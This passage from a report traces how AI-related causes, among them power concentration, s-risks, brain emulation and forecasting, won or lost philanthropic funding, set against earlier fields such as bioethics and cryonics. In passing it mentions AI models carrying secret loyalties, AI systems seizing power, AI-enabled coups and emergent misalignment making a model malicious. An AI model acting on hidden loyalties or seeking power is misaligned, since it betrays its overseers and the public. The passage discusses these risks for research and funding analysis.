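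Longview's description of the problem closely follows Forethought's. It lists three mechanisms: the replacement of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, exclusive access to the best systems, and models with singular loyalties, open or secret. So the report almost certainly shaped the call. It is harder to tell whether the report also persuaded Longview to spend the money. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*, Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to their donors. Longview's staff may have supported the group because they already shared its concerns.

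Longview justified its urgency by citing AI agents' growing ability to work alone and the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Grantmakers could have followed both trends without a news story, and the participants do not credit a scandal or a product launch with the field's growth.

### Other money, before and after

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* invited proposals for grants totalling up to $4 million. Reviewers began on the first batch on 30 July 2024, eight and a half months before Davidson and colleagues published their report. FLI eventually chose 13 projects. It funded *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup to investigate the influence of AI developers, and Formation Research to estimate how likely various permanent regimes are. Another grantee is building an index of how AI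 helps authoritarian governments.

These grants cover more than coups. FLI's concerns included monopolies, control of the media and AI systems that take power for themselves, and one of the 13 projects is developing a way to pay news organisations and other data owners when AI companies use their material. If the whole programme counts as part of the field, funding came before the landmark report, but a history limited to work on small groups seizing control would probably start with the report.

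The Survival and Flourishing Fund also created a separate "freedom" track for applications in 2024. The fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* defines freedom as people being able to pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund expected to give $2–4 million through the track in 2026 but recommended $31.22 million. Not all of that went to power concentration, so the full amount can't be counted as funding for this cause. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, also helped to found FLI, so the two early sources of funding are less independent than they look.

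A new source of funding appeared in September 2026, when the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which covers six subjects, including power concentration. An equal split would give power concentration about €8.3 million, or €1.2 million to €2.8 million a year.

Longview does not appear to have announced any awards from its call. Four grants at the top of its usual range, each lasting 18 months, would total $12 million, enough on their own to pass the rough threshold for a funded field. The cause now has more than one donor, but most of the organisations that 80,000 Hours associates with it, including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Institute for Law & AI, work mainly on other things. The cause is at or near the threshold, and the size of Longview's awards could determine whether it qualifies as a funded field.

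OpenAI, a frontier lab, publicly took up the subject in August 2026, after Longview's call had closed. Its Strategic Futures team studies how a free society should change to preserve individual rights once AI becomes transformative. Ball (2026) writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the team's founding idea is that concentration of power is, in the long run, the largest and most serious category of risk. Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, so the concern has reached people well outside effective altruism. He opposes domination by a few, but also the most radical decentralisation, because a world in which anyone can easily harm millions would be badly balanced too.

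The team came three months after Longview's call, so it cannot have prompted the call. Its position is also awkward, since the leaders of a company like OpenAI are among the people Davidson and colleagues consider most able to stage an AI-enabled coup. Ball writes that no single company should control the economy, but does so in a personal capacity, not on behalf of OpenAI.

### "Gradual Disempowerment"

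In January 2025, three months before the report on coups, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that describes how people could lose control of their future without a coup or a power-seeking AI system.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. AI could gradually replace humans in these roles, and each replacement might make sense to whoever chose it. As institutions needed people less, they would face less pressure to serve them. Citizens could try to correct this through politics, but money from an economy run largely by AI could influence politics and culture too. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity could permanently lose the ability to steer events.

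The fear that AI will concentrate power in a few people overlaps with the fear that it will disempower everyone. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its voters, which could leave a few executives in charge or, eventually, no human at all. 80,000 Hours uses the term "power concentration" only for cases where some people still hold power at the end, and treats the disempowerment of everyone as a separate problem.

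In *New 80k problem profile*, the post that introduced the longer profile, Hadshar named the paper one of the three best pieces of work on power concentration. The other two were the report on coups and *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about governments that no longer need their citizens' labour. 80,000 Hours also published a summary of the paper and an interview with David Duvenaud, one of its co-authors. But no large funder seems to have opened a call devoted to gradual disempowerment.

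The paper came out first and specialists admired both documents, so neither timing nor quality can explain the difference. A lack of career advice does not explain it well either, although the report on coups had an advantage because one of its co-authors wrote the main profile.

Organisation is a better explanation. Forethought had paid staff, contacts at AI companies, donors who already trusted it, and an employee responsible for finding people to work on coup risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* came from people who did not work at any of the organisations that 80,000 Hours lists as interested in power concentration. One of them, Raymond Douglas, published a list of research projects for others to take up, but publishing a list does not provide contracts for doing them.

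The proposed remedies differed too. A grantmaker can pay a team to audit a model for secret loyalties and check in a year whether the method works. It is much less clear what to fund if the problem comes from millions of reasonable decisions to use a cheaper worker. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes technical safeguards, which look fairly tractable, from structural forces, which might be too strong to change. With only two cases, we cannot separate this explanation from the one about organisation.

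Labels may also explain some of the difference. Longview's priority areas include "political economy for a changed world", which covers mass unemployment and governments whose revenue no longer depends on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, raises many of the same concerns. Ball's main worry at OpenAI is likewise that people could keep the right to vote but lose their influence because the state no longer needs their work or taxes. The paper's subject is therefore receiving money and staff, mostly under the name of power concentration.

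### A top problem that most people should leave alone

80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its highest level of priority, but for now it advises most people to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. A problem's importance doesn't determine how much another person could help, and this field has few jobs and no remedy that the charity is confident about. For someone well placed to help, though, 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is "pretty likely to be your best option".

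A Coefficient Giving staff member sounded more eager for recruits. Commenting under Hadshar's post, this person judged the risk to be at least as great as that of an AI takeover and hoped ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027. The commenter expected "rough going for the first 50 people" and offered to consider applications for career funding. Even a tenfold increase would mean only a few hundred people, so both statements can be right if the field needs a small number of pioneers and 80,000 Hours is addressing a far larger audience.

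The charity's other reason for caution is that the work could backfire. Detailed accounts of how a small group could take over might give ideas to someone who wants to. Publicity could also lead people who stand to gain from a takeover to organise against safeguards they would otherwise have ignored. General alarm could even lead each side to try to seize power because it expects the other to. Some remedies only shift the danger from one group to another. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies makes a coup by an executive harder, but it may give officials the control they would need for one of their own.

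Sharing the best models widely has a similar drawback. It prevents exclusive access, but it also gives more people dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety, so some concentration might reduce other risks from AI. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether the overall effect would be good or bad, and points out that the struggle to become that developer could itself lead people to make reckless decisions.

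In the profile, Hadshar recommends less adversarial language and describes "power grabs" as more provocative than "power concentration". 80,000 Hours changed the first phrase to the second in the title when it replaced the first version of the profile. Hadshar also favors practical safeguards, such as audits, over detailed studies of how a takeover might happen, because the safeguards are less useful to someone plotting one.

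Davidson and colleagues had already published a section on concrete paths to a coup. They had a reason to be open, since their plan depends on wide agreement. If powerful people do not know which of them will be able to seize control, each has a reason to support limits on all of them, but they can agree on those limits only by discussing the danger openly. That discussion can also be read by people who might attempt a coup.

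Longview handles the problem by screening applicants. It lists "threat modeling", the kind of study that Hadshar's profile treats as riskier, among the work it would like to fund. But it asks every applicant to explain how their results could be misused or drawn into party politics, and whether the work could make other extreme risks worse. It also judges whether applicants can make sound decisions on a sensitive subject. These checks apply only to people who seek Longview's funding, so they don't prevent anyone else from publishing a plan for a coup.

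## Causes that stayed small or lost their funding

Gradual disempowerment had a well-regarded paper but does not seem to have had a funding call of its own. Five other causes also had some of the tipping factors but then stayed small or lost a major source of funding. Two of the five have little to do with AI, but Open Philanthropy looked into them for lessons about spending on AI risk.

| Cause | Tipping factors it had | Money |
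|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build objects atom by atom) | A landmark book in 1986 | Modest gifts, mostly from philanthropists |
| Cryonics (keeping the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) | Dedicated organisations | Modest gifts, mostly from philanthropists |
| S-risk research | Founding texts, two organisations, a committed donor, a career-advice listing | About $3 million a year spent by the larger organisation |
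| Whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer) | A landmark roadmap in 2008, a small nonprofit | No reliable total, though neuroscience budgets pay for much related work |
| Forecasting | Several organisations, a dedicated fund at a large funder | Nearly $100 million from effective altruist donors, by a critic's estimate |

### How Muehlhauser chose his cases

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had just made misaligned AI a major priority and wanted to know how earlier donors had built up young fields. Muehlhauser collected possible examples from histories of philanthropy and from colleagues, then picked those that had helpful sources and most resembled AI risk research as it looked in mid-2016.

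He had limited confidence in the results. He examined only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and he warned that even this account might be substantially wrong because he had read or skimmed only a few of the main histories. He spent less time on the other fields and mostly gave no sources for particular claims about them.

His main conclusion was that donors have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and requests for proposals, and that these often work. A few hand-picked cases can't show how often they work. The two fields that grew unusually slowly, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, are therefore especially useful, but they are among the cases he studied quickly.

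### Bioethics, a cheap success

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants raised new questions, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment suggested that someone should examine doctors' conduct. Most doctors saw these questions as a distraction from treating patients. Theologians and philosophers began to work on them full time and called themselves bioethicists.

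Private donors paid for many of the institutions of bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the center's journal soon became the leading one in the field. The Kennedy Foundation funded a second institute in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the field could supply them. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984.

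Muehlhauser estimates that all this cost $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, or several times that in today's money. He believes the field would have grown much more slowly without the early donors, though he can't be sure. He thinks the donors did the obvious things and got lucky.

The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, explains the influence of American bioethicists in a way that relies less on luck. From 1903 the American Medical Association left ethical judgements to each doctor's conscience, so lawmakers who wanted an authoritative opinion had to look elsewhere. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. The comparison suggests that new technology alone does not create a field. But American foundations were also unusually willing to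 pay, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the missing authority from that of the money.

### Nanotechnology and cryonics

Eric Drexler's 1986 book described "assemblers", tiny machines that would place atoms precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Companies such as Alcor have offered cryonics since the 1960s and 1970s, but by the time of Muehlhauser's study they had preserved only about 250 people. Neither cause had attracted much funding or scientific attention.

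Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology approached the public before doing much technical work. The press coverage irritated chemists and cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things. They saw an unproven idea getting more attention than their own research, and some wrongly assumed it was also well funded. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these scientists, who were the most natural source of recruits and research funding.

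The established scientists then kept the newcomers out. By one account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed their professional societies' bylaws to block new members with ties to cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. This account comes from a cryonicist, and Muehlhauser warns that it may be biased.

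Drexler's book helped make the word "nanotechnology" famous, but other researchers received the money. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed a national nanotechnology programme into law. Its organisers largely excluded Drexler and preferred more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is work of that sort.

Both causes may have failed simply because the ideas were not feasible. When Muehlhauser wrote, nobody had revived a frozen person or built an assembler, and a chemist who thinks assemblers are impossible has good reason to oppose funding them, however their advocates behave. Muehlhauser accepts that doubts about feasibility may fully explain the slow growth. He calls his other explanations rough impressions and is very uncertain whether the quarrels made much difference.

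MIRI, like Drexler and the cryonicists, addressed the public first. It turned to technical research only years later, and many AI researchers stayed away, yet donors were making large grants by 2017. Starting with the public does not by itself prevent a cause from being funded. AI safety recovered once AI researchers such as Russell and Amodei took it up. Drexler and the cryonicists never won comparable support from scientists in neighbouring fields. This may be because they had offended those scientists or because the scientists were right to doubt them.

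### Suffering risks

S-risks are risks of astronomical suffering. A cruel regime might inflict such suffering on purpose, or an economy might produce it as a side effect, as factory farming does on a smaller scale. It could also arise naturally if suffering like that of wild animals existed throughout the universe.

The concern has had the usual supports for a long time. Brian Tomasik set it out in an early essay, and Max Daniel gave a widely cited introductory talk in 2017. Volunteers founded the organisation now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in July 2013. It spent $28,422 in 2014, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, which lists Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional donors. A decade later it had 17 employees. The following figures come from the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk*:

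| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |

The other specialist organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, is smaller and depends entirely on individual donors. It asked them for $200,000 in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

Hilton (2022), in the 80,000 Hours profile *'S-risks'*, estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. 80,000 Hours still has that figure on its website and has not updated it. Given the size of the two organisations, the total is probably still in that range.

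S-risk research nearly meets the definition of a funded field. CLR alone spent about $7.6 million from 2022 to 2024, so total spending since 2013 has probably passed $10 million. The money came from several donors, but most of the paid staff work for one organisation. AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, more than twenty times as many as s-risk research.

A shortage of money explains only part of the difference. CLR planned a smaller budget for 2023 because of a funding shortfall, and its income fell by almost a third between 2022 and 2024. However, it received much more than it spent in both 2022 and 2023, and at the end of 2024 it had net assets of about £2.6 million, more than a year's spending.

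Experienced people seem scarcer than money. In its annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR, 2025) reported that Jesse Clifton had stepped down as executive director in January and that the new research director had left in August. It had also cut back on community-building because of staff departures. That year's summer fellowship drew a record number of applications, but CLR took only four fellows so that it could supervise them well. A career-advice listing can bring in applicants, but CLR already had more than it could train. It hoped to raise $400,000 to hire several researchers and a community coordinator in 2026.

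Most donors interested in the long-term future also have priorities besides preventing suffering. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, though it admits this is hard to know because so little research exists. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might still put s-risks first because they could involve so much of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) takes roughly this view, and its *About us* gives reducing involuntary suffering as its main ethical focus. Donors who care as much about securing a good future as about avoiding a terrible one have less reason to prioritize s-risks over extinction.

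Even a willing donor would have trouble deciding what to fund. CLR's staff spend part of their time working out when an intervention would reduce s-risks and when it might increase them. They keep much of this research private, so newcomers can't learn from it and outside experts can't check it. 80,000 Hours advises people to understand the subject well before they try to achieve anything substantial, and knows of fewer good opportunities in this field than in its top priorities. This lack of clear projects probably best explains why the field is small, because it would account for both the large reserves and the cautious career advice.

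The field has also produced more than its small headcount suggests, because some of its work now continues under other names. CLR's research on conflict overlapped with Cooperative AI, which attracted much larger gifts. More recently, CLR staff helped to identify emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in other situations too. They study it because a malicious AI might deliberately cause suffering. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the work, which doesn't require any view about s-risks.

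### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, scientists would have to scan it in enough detail to reproduce its workings on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for this at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2008, six years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Each became the standard work on its subject, but only *Superintelligence* was followed by large grants from people worried about AI.

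The roadmap remained the main reference for more than fifteen years, even as microscopes and machine learning improved enormously. Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman began work on a replacement in November 2024. According to the project page for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), they had only meant to write a good article, but found that nobody had gathered the information they needed.

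*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly towards brain emulation. Including people in related parts of neuroscience, hardware and software would probably bring the total to no more than 5,000. By comparison, AI safety organisations had only about 400 full-time workers in 2022. Many of the relevant researchers work in ordinary neuroscience, so brain emulation looks much smaller as a cause than as a scientific subject.

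Neuroscience has also received far more money than readers of the 2008 roadmap could provide. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with about €1 billion for a decade. The project included goals related to Blue Brain, an attempt begun in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its goals proved harder to reach than expected.

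The dedicated organisations remained small. In December 2025 the nonprofit Carboncopies Foundation was still asking readers of *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) for donations to buy basic hardware and software. Forecasters did not expect effective altruists to provide much either. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will cryonics or brain-emulation research get $10m+ from EA funders before 2030?*, a small play-money market, put the probability at 36%. The question covers grants to both causes together over more than six years.

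Cost is one obvious reason for donors to stay away from brain emulation. Before scientists can emulate a brain, they need a connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. Such maps cost around $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and the price could fall to about $1 by 2030, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Even at $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion, because it has about 86 billion neurons. The roughly $7 million that the Future of Life Institute awarded to AI safety projects in 2015 would pay for less than 0.01% of that map.

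A map shows which neurons connect, but a working model also requires knowing how they behave together. Scientists can map much larger brains than they can record in action, so *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) recommends starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, whose whole brains researchers can already record. Work on insects is cheap enough for an ordinary foundation, so cost alone does not explain why so few donors supported even the early steps.

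Donors who worry about AI have another reason to wait. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. If very capable AI arrives in the next few years, an emulation might come too late to help anyone manage it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, examined this problem and relied mainly on the 2025 report for evidence. So the report has given people better material for judging the cause, but no large funding programme seems to have followed it yet.

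### The end of the Forecasting Fund

The forecasters that Coefficient Giving supported estimated the probability of future events, such as a war or a new AI ability, and later checked how accurate their estimates were. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund paid for prediction platforms, research on better methods, and tournaments on questions relevant to its other grants. It also tried to persuade people who make important decisions to use the forecasts. A commenter on the EA Forum put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Forecasting was a funded field, with several organisations, paid staff and repeated grants from more than one donor.

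| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Coefficient Giving announces an RFP in its newsletter |
| 6 February 2026 | Deadline for proposals |
| 25 February 2026 | Coefficient Giving says it is winding down the fund |
| 30 March 2026 | The fund stops operating |

The RFP, *AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning*, offered about $8–10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Part of the money was for AI systems that make forecasts or explain the reasoning behind them, and the rest was for helping people and AI models reason well. Applicants could propose, for example, automatic fact-checkers or tests of whether the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

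Coefficient Giving announced the closure 19 days after the deadline. It contacted every applicant and promised to finish evaluating the proposals, but said it expected to fund fewer projects than it had originally announced. The notice gave no new total.

Neither that notice nor the fund's own page gives a reason for the closure. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published by Coefficient Giving two weeks after the announcement, does not mention the closure. It reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its highest total, and that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026, so a general shortage of money is an unlikely explanation.

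Disappointment with the results is more plausible. Some people had doubted the programme from early on. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, the forum post about its launch, said they had been "somewhat addicted" to two forecasting websites and had spent what seemed, on reflection, too much time there, though the sites might mostly have replaced something worse. They were also uneasy about presenting top forecasters' probabilities as backed by science.

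The fullest criticism, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, came after the fund had closed, so it can't have caused the decision. Its author, a forecaster who had once ranked first on Manifold, estimates that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and could show few concrete benefits. Animal welfare groups can point to hens that no longer live in cages, and a malaria charity can estimate how many lives it has saved, but the author could not find similar examples of forecasts that led to demonstrably better decisions. The author thinks donors kept funding forecasting because it is fun and had become part of their culture.

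The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which had received tens of millions of dollars, replied that forecasts had informed some very important decisions, but that much of the evidence was confidential. The chief executive thought the fairest comparison was with think tanks, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. The critic responded that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. That warning is reasonable, but it does not answer the point about think tanks, since donors seldom ask think tanks for the kind of proof a malaria charity can give.

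The institute says it showed its confidential evidence mainly to its funders. If Coefficient Giving saw the evidence, it ended the fund anyway. The evidence may still be part of why Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund.

Another possible explanation is that forecasting no longer needed a separate budget. One commenter observed that the institute's defence would be almost empty without its AI examples, and concluded that forecasting should compete with other AI safety work. The institute's chief executive largely agreed that this was the right comparison. Coefficient Giving has moved the remaining grants into its AI programme, where forecasters compete in roughly this way.

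Two changes outside philanthropy may also have mattered. Kalshi and Polymarket, which run real-money prediction markets, have each raised billions of dollars, so forecasting as a whole no longer looks neglected. Coefficient Giving also expected AI systems to match or outperform the best human forecasters soon, which would make platforms for human forecasters less valuable. But it had already cited this expectation in the RFP as a reason to fund AI forecasting. Something else must have changed its mind within a few weeks, unless the staff who wrote the RFP and the leaders who closed the fund disagreed.

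The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) makes free software for estimates and forecasts, and had received money from Coefficient Giving and several other donors. Its founder announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would stop developing new software and have no full-time employees. The immediate reason was the founder's new job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, which took a key person out of a small field. The founder also described fundraising as difficult. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor that collapsed in 2022, and later Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had taken an interest in this kind of work, but both "closed fairly quickly".

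A request for proposals is weaker evidence of lasting support than it looks. Forecasting had reached the same stage as AI welfare and power concentration, with an open call from a large funder, but seven weeks after the application deadline its main funding programme no longer existed. The field had several organisations and more than one donor, which gave it some protection but could not make up for the loss of a funder that had been giving about $16 million a year.

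Some support for forecasting remains. 80,000 Hours still lists "AI-enhanced decision making" as an emerging priority, and EA Funds named forecasting among the supporting fields for its new Transformative AI Fund in 2026. Both treat forecasting mainly as a way to prepare for AI. A researcher who wants to improve forecasts about public health or war for reasons unrelated to AI now has fewer places to apply for funding.

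## What the cases share and where they differ

Comparing the six funded causes with those that stayed small or lost funding tests the usual explanations for success. A factor that was just as common in both groups can't explain why the six did better.

In the table, "first large money" means the earliest gift, budget or open call big enough to support a field. For the six funded causes, "before" and "after" refer to that date. A dash means there is no clear example.

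| Cause | First large money | Document | Organisation | Champion | Lab hire | Career listing | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | January 2015 | 2014, before | 2000, before | 2015–16, after | By 2017, after | Date unclear | – |
| Algorithmic bias | January 2017 | 2016, before | 2011, before | – | 2018, after | – | 2020, after |
| Cooperative AI | May 2021 | 2020, before | 2021, with the money | 2020, before | 2020, before | – | – |
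| Government institutes | April 2023 | 2021, before | By 2022, before | 2023, after | – | – | 2022, before |
| AI welfare | May 2025 | 2024, before | 2024, before | By 2025, before | 2024, before | Date unclear | 2022, before |
| Power concentration | May 2026 | 2025, before | By 2025, before | By 2026, before | 2026, after | 2025, before | – |
| *Comparison cases* | | | | | | | |
| Forecasting | Yes, but main fund closed in 2026 | 2015 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
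| S-risks | Only smaller grants | By 2017 | 2013 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | 2025 | – | – | – | 2025 | – |
| Whole brain emulation | None from donors worried about AI | 2008 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Molecular nanotechnology | None | 1986 | 1986 | – | – | – | – |
| Cryonics | None | 1964 | 1960s–70s | – | – | – | – |

Several entries are judgement calls. Karnofsky is listed as the champion for misaligned AI, although he committed Open Philanthropy only after Musk's pledge. Sunak likewise took up AI safety only after his government had funded the taskforce. Cooperative AI counts as having a lab hire because DeepMind employees co-wrote its founding paper, although DeepMind had not hired them for that purpose. Among the comparison cases, cryonics had Robert Ettinger's book *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) and forecasting had *Superforecasting* (2015) by Philip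 Tetlock and Dan Gardner. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology founded the Foresight Institute the year Drexler's book appeared.

### From document to money

| Cause | Landmark document | Time to first large money |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | *Superintelligence*, summer 2014 | About 6 months |
| Algorithmic bias | *Machine Bias*, May 2016 | 8 months |
| Cooperative AI | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, December 2020 | Under 5 months |
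| Government institutes | *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, 2021 | 16 to 27 months |
| AI welfare | *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, autumn 2024 | 6 to 8 months |
| Power concentration | *AI-Enabled Coups*, April 2025 | 13 months |

The gap has not shortened. The most recent cause had the longest gap, excluding the institutes, which depended on a government budget. Funders can now decide within days once they are interested, but that decision time is a different interval from the gap measured here.

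This way of measuring even favours finding an acceleration, because a report from April 2025 can count as a success by December 2026 only if money followed within 20 months. Recent documents that take longer to attract money are still among the comparison cases. *Gradual Disempowerment* has gone 23 months without a large funding call of its own, and the brain emulation roadmap has gone 18 years.

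The gaps are also short partly because of hindsight. People choose the landmark document after they know when the money came, and they tend to pick one published not long before. Measured from the founding of MIRI instead of Bostrom's book, the gap for misaligned AI is more than fourteen years. The gap for AI welfare is 21 months if measured from the checklist by Butlin, Long and colleagues, and the gap for power concentration is 18 years if measured from Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism. If smaller sums count, the funding could even come before the document. Ford paid Upturn almost three years before *Machine Bias*, and the Future of Life Institute was reviewing proposals on power concentration more than eight months before the report on coups.

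### The factors one by one

All twelve causes had a *landmark document*, so having one cannot explain why six of them did better. It may still be necessary. Only a cause that won funding without a written case could show otherwise, and none of the twelve did. A landmark document is best classed as a helpful condition.

The documents differ more in what a reader could do next. A student who had read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could run an experiment, and a grantmaker who had read *AI-Enabled Coups* could pay someone to audit a model for secret loyalties. A full map of a human brain was far beyond any donor's budget, and *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested no obvious place to intervene. Having affordable next steps seems to separate the two groups better than most of the six factors do. But forecasting also had plenty of affordable projects, and such projects are easier to see in a cause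 once you know it was funded.

Five of the six funded causes had an *organisation* before the first large money arrived, and five of the six comparison cases had one too. An inventory on the EA Forum, *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation*, listed the bodies that handled donations, careers and coordination for each cause. It named none for biosecurity, apart from informal networks and a planned hub in Boston, but named the Center on Long-Term Risk for s-risks. Coefficient Giving is now urgently expanding its work on biosecurity, while s-risk research remains small. An organisation is therefore another helpful condition. It lets a cause use an opportunity quickly, as Forethought did, but does not reliably create opportunities.

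*Champions* come closest to being a cause of funding. Five of the six funded causes had one at some point, compared with two of the six comparison cases. If seven of the twelve causes had been given champions at random, at least five of the seven would have been funded causes about 12% of the time, so even this difference could be luck. The explanation is also nearly circular, since a large grant almost always needs approval from someone with authority over grants. Ford's early spending on algorithmic bias presumably had a sponsor inside the foundation too, though the public record doesn't single one out. Having a champion is still a likely cause of funding, but it comes last in a chain of causes.

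*Lab hires* are mainly a sign that a cause already has support. Google hired Gebru a year after the $27 million fund opened, and OpenAI introduced its team on power concentration after Longview's call had closed. AI welfare is the exception, because Fish joined Anthropic before the first large call, though he already belonged to the small group behind the landmark document. None of the comparison cases had a lab hire, but this is weak evidence because frontier labs did not exist when cryonics and nanotechnology were new.

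*Career-advice listings* are at most helpful, and they help a cause grow more than they help it get its first money. 80,000 Hours has covered s-risks, forecasting and gradual disempowerment. Power concentration is the only funded cause with a listing that clearly predates its first large funding call, and that listing drew heavily on the landmark report.

*Triggering events* probably cause funding only in some conditions. Specialists were already prepared when ChatGPT was released, and the release brought public money within months. The LaMDA episode came without prepared specialists and didn't bring public money. The comparison cases can't test this factor because none of them had such an event. A fair test would need several scandals that made headlines but didn't produce a field, and such episodes are easy to forget.

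### Four routes to funding

In three of the six causes (misaligned AI, AI welfare and power concentration), a document helped persuade a funder, though in different ways. Karnofsky learned little from Bostrom's text but a great deal from how experts received it, whereas Longview adopted much of Forethought's analysis directly.

Cooperative AI shows how a donor can commission a field. The subject already had a defining paper but no organisation of its own until CERR paid for one. Bioethics had grown in a similar way with money from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations.

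Coefficient Giving tried this route again in 2026. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10–30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The call is meant to fund research, policy, implementation and field-building, not the development of AI tools for particular diseases. A single call on this scale could pay for a small field. On this route, the field's landmark document may come last, written by someone the donor already funds.

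The government institutes depended on an event occurring when people were prepared to act, the pattern Kingdon's model of policy windows describes. Their supporters had to be available when ministers wanted help, but they did not have to persuade a foundation that the field was worth creating.

Algorithmic bias followed a fourth route, in which civil-rights groups took up a harm that had already been measured. This route also brought unusual attention from governments. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff note that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include large sections on ethics. The other five causes could not easily have followed this route, because they mostly concerned harms that had not happened yet or that nobody could demonstrate.

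### A sociological theory of new fields

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) draw on successes and failures to explain how new ideas gain a permanent place in academic life. They treat a new school of thought much like a social movement. The school's members act together to change what a discipline studies or how it works, and they meet resistance because success would redistribute jobs, money and prestige.

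The two sociologists propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when respected people in the field are dissatisfied with its direction. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get jobs, funding and prestige, and have places to spend time with potential recruits. Members also have to present their ideas in a way that connects with what others in the field already care about.

The point about presentation fits these cases best. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the name "Cooperative AI" and the work on safe Pareto improvements each put a worry into terms other researchers already valued. Drexler and the cryonicists antagonised the scientists whose support they needed.

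Respected supporters also mattered, but less consistently. Russell helped make misalignment a legitimate subject, and Chalmers did the same for AI welfare. Forecasting lost its main fund even though it had the support of Tetlock, a well-known psychologist. The proposition about resources has the same weakness as the explanation based on champions, because access to funding is part of the success it is meant to explain.

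The theory fits two of the causes poorly. Civil-rights groups started work on algorithmic bias from outside universities, and the government institutes were not an attempt to reform a discipline.

Some of the people in these histories had studied the theory. While running MIRI, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for its website in July, just as *Superintelligence* was coming out (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Three years later he published his case studies of early fields for Open Philanthropy. Frickel told him that the theory was "still under development" as a recipe for experts who want to change their field. Frickel also rejected the idea that science simply follows the best arguments, and thought that the ideas that win are those whose supporters build alliances.

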